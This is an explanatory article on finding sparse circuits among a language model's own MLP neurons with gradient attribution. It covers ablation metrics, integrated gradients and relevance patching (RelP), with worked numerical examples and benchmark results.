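# Finding sparse circuits among a language model's own neurons with gradient attribution

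## What is a circuit among a model's own neurons, and why was it thought hard to find?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. Much of the work consists of looking for circuits, which are small sets of units inside a network, with the connections between them, that each account for one behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. The network's own neurons are the obvious units to try because they are already there, but for several years most researchers in the field thought they were the wrong units and trained auxiliary networks to supply better ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) disputed this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reporting among other things that one or two hundred neurons can account for a model's choice of verb form.

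### Where the neurons sit

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It converts each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token position to another, while the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as the feedforward block) processes each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they started from and do not replace it, so every position holds a running sum of all contributions so far. This sum is the residual stream, and later layers read from it. With $r^{(i)}$ for the residual stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ for the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ for the MLP output,

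$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}.$$

After the last layer, the model turns the sum into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation.

Early transformers had a plain MLP layer: a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function on each coordinate, and a second multiplication. Most recent ones have a gated version. The commonest is SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted gated variant, with Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral as examples. For an input $x$, which is the residual stream after a normalisation step, it computes

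$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}h.$$

Here $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The neurons are the coordinates of $h$. Neuron $i$ has its own row in each of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. The dot products of these rows with $x$ are $g_i$ and $u_i$ respectively, and the neuron's activation is $h_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i$. If $g_i = 2$ and $u_i = 1.5$, the activation is about 2.64. If $g_i = -4$ and $u_i$ stays the same, the gate is almost closed, but the activation is still about −0.11 rather than zero.

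The down projection $W_{\text{down}}$ then multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's column and adds up the results. Each neuron therefore moves the residual stream along a fixed line, by an amount proportional to its activation. Because the activation's sign determines which way the neuron moves the stream along that line, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count every gated neuron as two features, one for positive and one for negative activations.

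A model's neurons are the coordinates of $h$, which are easy to confuse with the coordinates of the MLP output $m$. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model Arora and colleagues study, $h$ has 14,336 coordinates and $m$ has 4,096, and every coordinate of $m$ mixes all 14,336 neurons. If someone rotated the residual stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would compute exactly what it did before, leaving aside some details of normalisation. An individual coordinate of the residual stream or of an MLP output is therefore not special. Rotating $h$ would change what the model computes, because the nonlinearity and the product act on each coordinate separately. The standard term for a coordinate system fixed by the computation in this way is a *privileged basis*, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from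 the Inside*.

Arora and colleagues suspect that this is why circuits of neurons are so much smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates. They also point out that earlier circuit research compared learned features with MLP outputs. Neurons thus got part of their bad reputation from tests of MLP outputs, not of the neurons themselves.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

The literature uses "sparse" for two properties, and the dispute makes little sense until they are apart.

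Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on any one token. It is common in networks that use the ReLU nonlinearity, which turns every negative number into exactly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) reports about 93% zeros for Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model whose feedforward blocks use a squared ReLU. Gated layers with SiLU do not produce such zeros. *Stochastic activations* (2025) lists SiLU as "not sparse" and reports 80% zeros for a model that switched to ReLU during fine-tuning.

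However, a nonzero activation can still make little difference to the output. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, tested how many activations a gated model can do without. For each activation vector, they kept the largest entries, set the rest to zero, and looked for the highest share of zeros at which the model still had 99% of its original accuracy. Of the vectors inside the MLP layer, the neuron activations tolerated the most zeros, and larger models generally tolerated more. So a dense layer doesn't need all of its neuron activations for each token. But the neurons left after zeroing differ from token to token, and together they serve everything the model is doing at that point, from grammar to topic to formatting.

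Circuit sparsity means that only a few neurons affect a given behaviour, such as number agreement. A neuron can be strongly active without affecting that behaviour. If its activation is 3.0 on every prompt, singular or plural, it cannot be what switches the model from "is" to "are". Other neurons vary a good deal, but push the residual stream in directions that affect other predictions. A model can therefore have almost every neuron active on every token and still use very few of them for one particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues claim circuit sparsity but not activation sparsity, which would be a false claim for models such as Llama.

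The search space is large. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. The model runs the same neurons at every token position, and a neuron may matter at the subject noun but not one word later, so Arora and colleagues count each neuron at each position as a separate candidate. A ten-token prompt gives about 4.6 million candidates.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

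Researchers gave up on neurons mainly because they found that many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to their definition. A polysemantic neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and interventions on it must affect the model's behaviour with respect to both. Knowing that such a neuron is active is not enough to know which concept it is responding to.

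The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for some concept. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these extra directions for features, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. In a toy example, three features lie in a plane at angles of 120 degrees, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first coordinate responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so neither coordinate corresponds to a single feature.

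Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis, and nobody has established it for large language models. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but these are weak evidence for it because they can arise in other ways. The survey cites work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own.

This raises two worries about circuits. The first is that they would be too large. If a concept is a direction that cuts across hundreds of neurons, a circuit that uses the concept has to contain hundreds of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda argue in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that interpretable features tend to be dense combinations of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing a feature through an MLP layer may require tracking an infeasible number of neurons.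 The second worry is that the circuits would be hard to interpret, since even a circuit of twenty neurons explains little if each neuron has five meanings.

By itself, polysemanticity only threatens to make neurons hard to interpret. A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and chemical formulas can still be decisive in a sentence about parents, where no chemistry comes up. Observing what individual neurons respond to could not show whether circuits are large, which is a separate empirical question. Even the difficulty of interpreting a neuron depends on how strongly it is active. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were polysemantic over the broad range of their activations, but about as easy to interpret as learned features at their very highest activations.

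### Learned substitutes and what they cost

If neurons are the wrong units, one response is to train better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to reproduce an activation vector $x$ by way of a much longer vector $f$, most of whose entries are zero. In the version that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d,$$

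and training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$ on the total activity in $f$. A larger $\lambda$ buys fewer active features and a worse copy. The entries of $f$ are the features, and they are often much easier to label than neurons. In a circuit for subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues could attach descriptions such as "plural nouns" and "promotes plural verb forms" to the nodes.

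An SAE describes a vector at one place in the model but not how the MLP layer computed it, and gradients through the layer are valid only for the input they were computed on. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature after the MLP layer that becomes active because of an earlier feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt can establish this, but not whether a feature for English surnames would have had the same effect on another prompt.

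Their remedy was the transcoder, which imitates the layer itself. It takes the MLP's input, forms sparse features $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$ and outputs $W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$; training pushes this output towards the true MLP output, again with a penalty on activity. Each feature then has one input direction (its encoder) and one output direction (its decoder). The direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token position, is

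$$z_i \,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j),$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of $i$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$ the encoder direction of $j$. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product comes from the weights, so it holds for every input.

Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature contributes to the MLP output of its own layer and all later layers. Replacing every MLP layer with transcoders gives a learned replacement model, and researchers trace circuits in this model instead of the original.

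The substitute has to be trained for each model under study, and again for each checkpoint if the question is how a circuit develops. It also never matches the original exactly, and the reconstruction error goes into terms that nobody can interpret. On a single prompt, a researcher can get an exact match by adding these error terms back and freezing the attention patterns and normalisation factors. Barez and colleagues report that without such repairs, the cross-layer replacement for an 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of the prompts.

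The features also have problems. In feature splitting, one feature of a small SAE becomes several in a larger one, so the units of analysis depend on the SAE size the researcher chose. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate where it should because a more specific one has taken over part of its direction. In the survey's example, a "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on the word "short", but a feature for that word does. Two training runs that differ only in random seed can also produce quite different dictionaries, which often share less than half of their features. The substitutes can still be useful, but a circuit built from them partly describes the substitute.

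Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The weight-sparse models had circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same pretraining loss. However, the method requires training new models from scratch, and these are very inefficient to train and run. It has so far produced only preliminary results for existing dense models.

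These drawbacks call for a careful comparison with plain neurons, but Arora and colleagues complain that there had hardly been one. Ameisen and colleagues did compare their cross-layer transcoders with neurons, but they selected the neurons by how active they were. This tested activation sparsity rather than circuit sparsity, which would have required selecting neurons by how much they contributed to the output.

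### Ablation, faithfulness and completeness

Formally, a circuit $C = (V, E)$ is a sparse subgraph of the model's computation, with nodes $V$ (here, neurons at particular token positions) and edges $E$ for the influence of one node on another. The test of a circuit is ablation: replace the activations of some nodes with fixed values that carry no information about the present input, let the rest of the model run, and see what happens to the output. Arora and colleagues mostly use mean ablation, where the fixed value is the node's average over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Running the circuit means ablating everything outside it:

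$$C(x) = M\big(x;\ \mathrm{do}(v = \mathbb{E}_{d\sim\mathcal{D}}[v(d)])\ \text{for all } v \notin V\big).$$

Here $M$ is the full model and "do" marks a forced value. (The equation as printed in their paper has $v \in V$, which would ablate the circuit itself; the text around it makes clear that they ablate the complement.)

Setting nodes to zero is simpler, but a neuron may rarely be zero, and the model then runs in a state that never occurs in practice. Setting them to their mean keeps whatever information the examples in the dataset share. If $\mathcal{D}$ holds only sentences that break off just before a verb, the average activations already carry the information that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

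To score the result one needs a measure $m$ of the behaviour. For verb agreement it is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Write $m(M)$ for its value in the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ for its value with every node ablated, $m(C)$ with everything outside the circuit ablated and $m(\bar{C})$ with the circuit itself ablated, each as an average over the test prompts. Then

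$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit preserves on its own, and its ideal value is 1. Completeness is the share that remains without the circuit, so its ideal value is 0, although the name suggests that higher is better.

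In an invented example, suppose the intact model's logit for "are" exceeds its logit for "is" by 4.0 after plural subjects, and by 0.5 when every neuron is fixed at its mean activation. (Some gap can remain because only neurons count as nodes here, so attention still runs.) The neurons therefore account for 3.5 logits of the gap. If the gap is 3.3 when only the circuit's neurons keep their real activations, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.8. If the gap is 0.85 when the circuit is ablated and all other neurons keep their real activations, completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.1. These scores would indicate a good circuit, since faithfulness should be high and completeness, as measured here, should be low.

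If the preference had dropped only to 2.6, completeness would be 0.6, with faithfulness still at 0.8. The circuit could produce most of the preference on its own, but so could the rest of the model, presumably because other neurons duplicate what the circuit does. An account of the behaviour that left those neurons out would be badly incomplete. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If some neurons outside the circuit normally push the model toward "is", ablating them may raise the preference to 4.7, which gives a faithfulness of 1.2. A value above 1 therefore means the circuit fails to match the full model, much as a value below 1 does.

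Both metrics evaluate a circuit that someone has already proposed. Finding one by brute force would mean ablating each neuron at each position and rerunning the model each time, which would take several million runs for a ten-token prompt. Marks and colleagues note that the computation needed to test components one by one grows with their number, whereas gradients can estimate the effects of all of them at once from a fixed number of passes through the model.

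## How does gradient attribution score a neuron?

To test a circuit by ablation, we first have to choose its neurons. Arora and colleagues score every neuron at every token position for its contribution to the behaviour, and keep the neurons with the highest scores. Each score estimates how the output would change if we replaced the neuron's activation at that position and let the rest of the model run as usual. Estimating this with gradients takes little compute, but the plain gradient can be badly wrong, and most of the methods below are attempts to correct it.

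### The effect of replacing one activation

Take a prompt $x$ such as "The parents", with $m$ again the logit difference between the correct and the wrong verb form. Write $v(x)$ for a neuron's activation on this prompt and $v'$ for some reference value. The neuron's effect is

$$\mathrm{Effect}(v) = m(x) - m\big(x;\ \mathrm{do}(v = v')\big).$$

A positive effect means the neuron supports the correct verb. The reference value can be zero, an average over a dataset, or the neuron's activation on a second prompt that calls for the other verb form, such as "The parent". Replacing an activation with its value on a second prompt is usually called activation patching.

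Measuring the effect directly takes one extra run of the model for each neuron at each token. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion such neuron-token pairs for a single 1,024-token prompt in Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B. Direct measurement is impractical even in much smaller cases. Llama 3.1 8B has 4.6 million pairs per ten-token prompt, so 300 such prompts would need 1.4 billion runs. At a thousand runs per second, that would take sixteen days for one behaviour.

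### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a straight-line estimate. Let $\varphi(a)$ be the value of $m$ when the neuron's activation is $a$ and everything after it responds normally. Near the actual activation $v(x)$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\varphi(v') \approx \varphi(v(x)) + (v' - v(x))\,\varphi'(v(x)).$$

Rearranging this, and writing $\Delta v = v(x) - v'$, gives the estimated effect

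$$\varphi(v(x)) - \varphi(v') \approx \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 after "The parents" and 0.5 after "The parent", and the gradient is 0.4 logits per unit of activation. The estimated effect is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 logits.

Backpropagation reduces the computation needed because it works backwards from the output by the chain rule, computing the derivative for every activation on the way. One pair of prompts takes two forward passes, to get each neuron's two activations, and one backward pass, to get all the gradients.

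Kramár and colleagues sort the nodes by the size of their estimated effect, then apply real activation patching from the top of the list down. This removes neurons whose effects were overestimated. Neurons whose effects were underestimated are harder to catch, because they sit too far down the list to be tested. The paper is mostly about these false negatives.

### Saturation and cancellation

The straight-line estimate is exact if $\varphi$ is a straight line. It fails badly if $\varphi$ is a curve that is flat at the actual activation but not at the reference value. Attention produces curves like this because, if a neuron affects how strongly a later position attends to one token rather than another, the attention weight follows the logistic function $\sigma$, which is nearly flat at both ends.

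Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and it feeds straight into $\sigma$. Replacing the activation would lower the weight from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of about 0.50. But $\sigma$ is saturated at 6, where its slope is only 0.0025, so the estimate is 6 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.015, less than a thirtieth of the true effect. If the two prompts are swapped, the slope is taken at 0, where it is 0.25, and the estimated change is 1.5 in size, about three times the true effect.

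Cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects can also make the estimate wrong. The direct effect comes from what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and the indirect effect comes through later layers that take this contribution as input. The indirect effect often opposes the direct one. Suppose the direct effect is 5.0 logits and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 5.0 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true total.

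Kramár and colleagues fix each problem separately. For saturated attention, they recompute the attention weights exactly with the replaced query or key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. For cancellation, they set the gradient through one layer to zero, compute all the scores, repeat this for every layer, and average the absolute values. Effects that cancel by accident usually stop cancelling when one layer's response is removed. Two of the worst false negatives that this corrected had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect if cancellation had caused them. But this method needs one backward pass per layer, which would be 32 for Llama 3.1 8B.

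Methods also differ in how they average over prompts. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute value of the estimate, so a neuron that helps on some prompts and hurts on others still gets a high score. Arora and colleagues average the signed value, which favours neurons whose effect has the same sign across the whole dataset. This suits a task like agreement, where every prompt has a correct answer.

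### Integrated Gradients

The trouble with saturation is that the gradient describes only one end of the path from $v'$ to $v(x)$. Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along the whole path. They designed it to attribute a network's output $F$ to its inputs. For input coordinate $i$ and a baseline input $x'$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

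The IG scores of all input coordinates add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called conservation. In practice, an average over $n$ steps approximates the integral, and each step needs its own backward pass.

For the logistic function between 0 and 6, the exact integral gives 0.4975, which is the true change. Averaging over ten equal steps, taken at 0.6, 1.2 and so on up to 6, gives 0.42. This is much closer than 0.015 but still 15% too low, because ten steps are too coarse to follow the slope's rapid change near 0.

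A neuron is not an input, and researchers have extended IG to neurons in several ways that can give different scores. Marks and colleagues, who found agreement circuits among SAE features, move the activation itself from its reference value to its actual value while the rest of the model stays on the original prompt:

$$\mathrm{IGact}_v = \Delta v\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial m\big(x;\ \mathrm{do}(v = v' + \tfrac{i}{n}\Delta v)\big)}{\partial v}.$$

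If one neuron moves by itself and $n$ is large, its score equals the effect of activation patching, but every neuron then needs its own series of runs. Scoring thousands of neurons with a few passes requires moving many of them together. The scores then add up to the neurons' joint effect, but each score may differ from the effect of replacing that neuron alone.

IG on inputs, a variant by Hanna and colleagues (2024), moves the input vectors instead. The model runs on blends $x^{(i)} = x' + \tfrac{i}{n}(x - x')$ of the two prompts' token vectors, and the neuron takes whatever activation results:

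$$\mathrm{IGinp}_v = \Delta v\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial m(x^{(i)})}{\partial v}.$$

This formula treats the activation as if it changed by the same amount at every step. An older method called conductance uses the actual changes:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_v = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial m(x^{(i)})}{\partial v}\,\big(v(x^{(i)}) - v(x^{(i-1)})\big).$$

Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in one step, where the gradient is 0.1, and from 0.9 to 1.0 in a second step, where the gradient is 2.0. Conductance is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.29. IG on inputs gives 1.0 × (0.1 + 2.0)/2 = 1.05, because it weights the two gradients equally even though the second applied to only a tenth of the change. Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled of these methods and note that recent benchmarks don't use it.

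In their comparisons on neurons, they use the activation version of integrated gradients (IG) with ten steps, which requires ten backward passes. They object that IG takes a lot of compute and is imprecise because it is a numerical approximation, so they turned to a method that needs only one backward pass.

### Freezing the nonlinearities

That method is relevance patching, or RelP, by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*. Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time and kept the other group's name for it. The formula is the same as in attribution patching, except that the gradient comes from a linearised backward pass:

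$$\mathrm{RelP}_v = \Delta v\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde m}{\partial v}.$$

The tilde means that certain quantities are held constant in computing the derivative. The rules for choosing them come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that distributes the output backwards, layer by layer, over the activations that produced it. There are four rules for a Llama model.

The normalisation step before each attention and MLP layer divides the residual stream by its overall size:

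$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}},$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the mean of the squared coordinates and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. RelP freezes the denominator. For a vector (3, 4), the denominator is 3.54 and $y_1$ is 0.85. The ordinary gradient gives the first coordinate a contribution of 0.54 to $y_1$ and the second a contribution of −0.54. The two add up to zero, because doubling the whole vector would leave $y_1$ where it was. With the denominator frozen, the first coordinate contributes 0.85 and the second nothing.

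In the MLP layer, RelP freezes the factor $\sigma(z)$ in $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$ at its value on the prompt and treats SiLU as multiplication by that number. This differs most from using the ordinary gradient when the gate is nearly closed. At $z = -4$, SiLU is −0.07, and the frozen version gives the same value, but $z$ times the ordinary derivative is +0.21, which has the wrong sign and three times the magnitude. The same rule applies to GELU, which GPT-2 and the Pythia models use, because it is also $z$ times a factor between 0 and 1.

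Attention at position $q$ computes a weighted sum $\sum_k A_{qk}v_k$ of value vectors (this $v_k$ is not a neuron). RelP freezes the weights $A_{qk}$, so gradients pass through the values but not through the calculation of the weights. Leaving out that calculation removes the saturation problem in attention, but it also means RelP misses neurons that work by changing where the model attends.

The last rule concerns the gated product $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$ in the MLP layer. Both factors depend on the same input, so an ordinary gradient counts the input once through each factor. RelP halves the gradient through the product. Software can do this by adding half the product to a frozen copy of that half, which leaves the value unchanged but halves the derivative.

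For example, a neuron with a single input of 1, a gate weight of 2 and an up weight of 3 has $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, so its activation is 2 × 0.881 × 3 = 5.28. Without the input it would be 0, so the input is responsible for all 5.28. The ordinary gradient times the input is 11.83. Freezing $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ turns the neuron into $0.881 \times 2x \times 3x = 5.28\,x^2$, whose gradient at $x = 1$ is 10.57. This is exactly twice the activation, so halving it gives 5.28.

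Arora and colleagues call the linearised language model a "replacement model". Other researchers use the same term for a model whose MLPs they have swapped for trained transcoders, but linearising the model requires no training. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper on describing circuits automatically, makes explicit that the linearisation changes the backward pass and leaves the forward pass intact. All the ablations that test the resulting circuits run on the original model.

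### Why the halved scores add up

The halving looks like a trick that happens to work for one example, but it follows from a theorem by Euler. A function $f$ is homogeneous of degree $k$ if scaling its input by $\alpha$ scales its output by $\alpha^k$:

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = k\,\alpha^{k-1} f(x),$$

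and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = k\,f(x).$$

For a function of degree $k$, the inputs times their gradients add up to $k$ times the output. Conservation requires this sum to equal the output.

A linear map has degree 1 and needs no correction. Attention with frozen weights is linear, as is normalisation with a frozen denominator. Ordinary normalisation has degree 0 if one ignores $\epsilon$, which is why the contributions of 0.54 and −0.54 cancelled. The gated MLP with frozen SiLU factors $s = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)$ is

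$$h(x) = s \odot W_{\text{gate}}x \odot W_{\text{up}}x.$$

Scaling $x$ by $\alpha$ scales both products with $x$ by $\alpha$, so $h(\alpha x) = \alpha^2 h(x)$ and $h$ is homogeneous of degree 2. The inputs times their gradients therefore add up to $2h(x)$, and halving the sum gives $h(x)$.

Without the half rule, each gated MLP on a path would double the path's weight. A path through five of them would count 32 times as much as it should, and a path through all 32 MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B would count more than four billion times as much. Early neurons would get enormous scores merely because their influence can pass through many later MLPs.

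With all the rules in place, each layer passes back the same total attribution it receives from the layer above, provided that no layer adds a constant bias. The contributions of the input vectors then add up to the output being explained. Adding up the scores of all neurons in the model does not give this output, because when a neuron in layer 3 acts through a neuron in layer 10, both get credit for the same effect. The neuron scores also leave out contributions that bypass the MLP layers.

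Conserving the total doesn't guarantee that the scores identify which inputs matter, though. Splitting the output evenly among all the inputs would also conserve it. The proof also assumes a baseline of zero. If the input in the example falls from 1 to 0.9 instead, the activation falls by 1.11, while the ordinary gradient predicts 1.18 and the half rule predicts 0.53. For a small change, the ordinary gradient is right by definition, and RelP underestimates the effect by about half for each gated layer along the path.

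The argument for RelP has to be that ablations are not small changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to prefer frozen quantities, developed for a related method called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). Ablating one component shrinks the residual stream a little, and the normalisation step then amplifies everything that remains. An ordinary gradient includes this compensation, which makes the component look less important. Attention can compensate as well. If two positions carry the same information and one loses attention weight, the other gains it, and the output hardly changes. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad. If two soldiers both fire fatal shots, stopping only one of them changes nothing, so each looks innocent when considered alone.

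A faithfulness test ablates almost every neuron in the model at once, so the effect of replacing a single activation, which this section began with, is not quite the right target either. A method can estimate that effect somewhat inaccurately and still select good circuits. GIM freezes the normalisation and halves gradients through products, much as RelP does, and Edin and colleagues found that the two changes helped considerably more together than separately. They adjust the gradient through the attention weights rather than freezing them, because they think freezing discards information that may be crucial.

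### Scoring with and without a counterfactual

All these methods need a reference value $v'$. In paired scoring, it is the neuron's activation on a counterfactual prompt $x'$, and the RelP score is

$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde m}{\partial v}.$$

A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, so paired scoring isolates whatever differs between the prompts, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. But someone has to write a suitable counterfactual for every prompt, usually from a template, and for many behaviours it is unclear what the counterfactual should be.

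Unpaired scoring uses a reference value of zero and needs no second prompt:

$$v(x)\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde m}{\partial v}.$$

Without pairing, a neuron that is always active can get a high score on a single prompt, but this effect largely averages out over a balanced dataset. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 after plural subjects and 1.0 after singular ones, and each unit of activation raises "are" over "is" by 0.2 logits. Its unpaired score is 0.6 on plural prompts. On singular prompts, where "is" is correct, the gradient changes sign and the score is −0.2, so the average is 0.2. The paired score is 0.4 on both kinds of prompt. If the gradients are about the same size on both, unpaired scores average half as large as paired ones, and the ranking does not change. A neuron fixed at 3.0 averages zero with either score.

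This probably explains why the paired and unpaired versions of RelP gave similar rankings in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026). The paper ranked the neurons of Pythia-1B, a small open model, on phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". The two versions ranked the top 50 neurons identically and shared 944 of the top 1,024.

We shouldn't expect such close agreement when the output being explained has no natural contrast. To trace an answer such as "Austin", Arora and colleagues explain the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron that raises all five on every prompt would then score highly, although it has nothing to do with Texas. For their unpaired scores, they compare each neuron's activation with zero, but in evaluation they usually ablate neurons to their mean, which changes nothing if the neuron is constant. When they also tested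 ablation to zero, RelP still did better than IG.

### How accurate are the scores?

The most direct test is to compare the estimates with the effects measured by activation patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters, using indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They used 100 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. For each model, they computed the correlation between estimated and measured effects in the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs.

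RelP had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where both correlations were above 0.96. The largest gains were for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.006, so the ordinary gradient was useless there, while RelP reached 0.956. The gain was small in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.910 to 0.952.

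These numbers don't transfer directly to neurons. The researchers patched the whole output of a layer at one position and added up the scores over its coordinates, which can hide errors in the individual scores. They also did not freeze the attention weights, so their method differs somewhat from the one Arora and colleagues use. RelP did worst on Qwen2 7B, the largest model and the closest in size to Llama 3.1 8B, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62. Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same kind of gated MLP, but gating can hardly explain the low correlations, because the smaller Qwen2 0.5B has it too and reached 0.981 for MLP outputs.

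Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also looked for verb-agreement circuits in Pythia-70M, a very small model. Among SAE features, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those IG found with ten steps, and among what they call neurons, its circuits were more faithful than IG's. Roughly 1,500 of these neurons were needed to explain half of the behaviour, while about 100 features explained most of it. These "neurons" were presumably coordinates of layer outputs, because the experiment follows the setup of Marks and colleagues, whose baseline, according to Arora and colleagues, consisted of MLP outputs. The result therefore may not contradict Arora and colleagues, although it seems to.

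*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides a broader comparison. Its circuit track covers indirect objects, addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and challenging sets of school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers, and methods usually score the connections between them. Edge attribution patching, the plain gradient method, multiplies the change in one node's output by the gradient at the input of the other.

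The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and ablates everything else by inserting activations from a counterfactual prompt. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the connections, one of the two summary scores is the circuit-model distance (CMD),

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - \mathrm{Faithfulness}(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

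CMD is zero if circuits of every size behave exactly like the full model. A faithfulness of 0.9 at every size gives a CMD of 0.1, and so does a faithfulness of 1.1. The other summary score is the area under the faithfulness curve. It is higher when circuits outperform the full model, so it suits a search for components that help with the task rather than for everything the model does.

Arora and colleagues put RelP gradients into the benchmark's two best attribution methods and reported the better variant for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three runs. They took the other results from the original benchmark. Lower is better:

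| Method | Indirect objects | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Same, with IG on inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Same, with IG on activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
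| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

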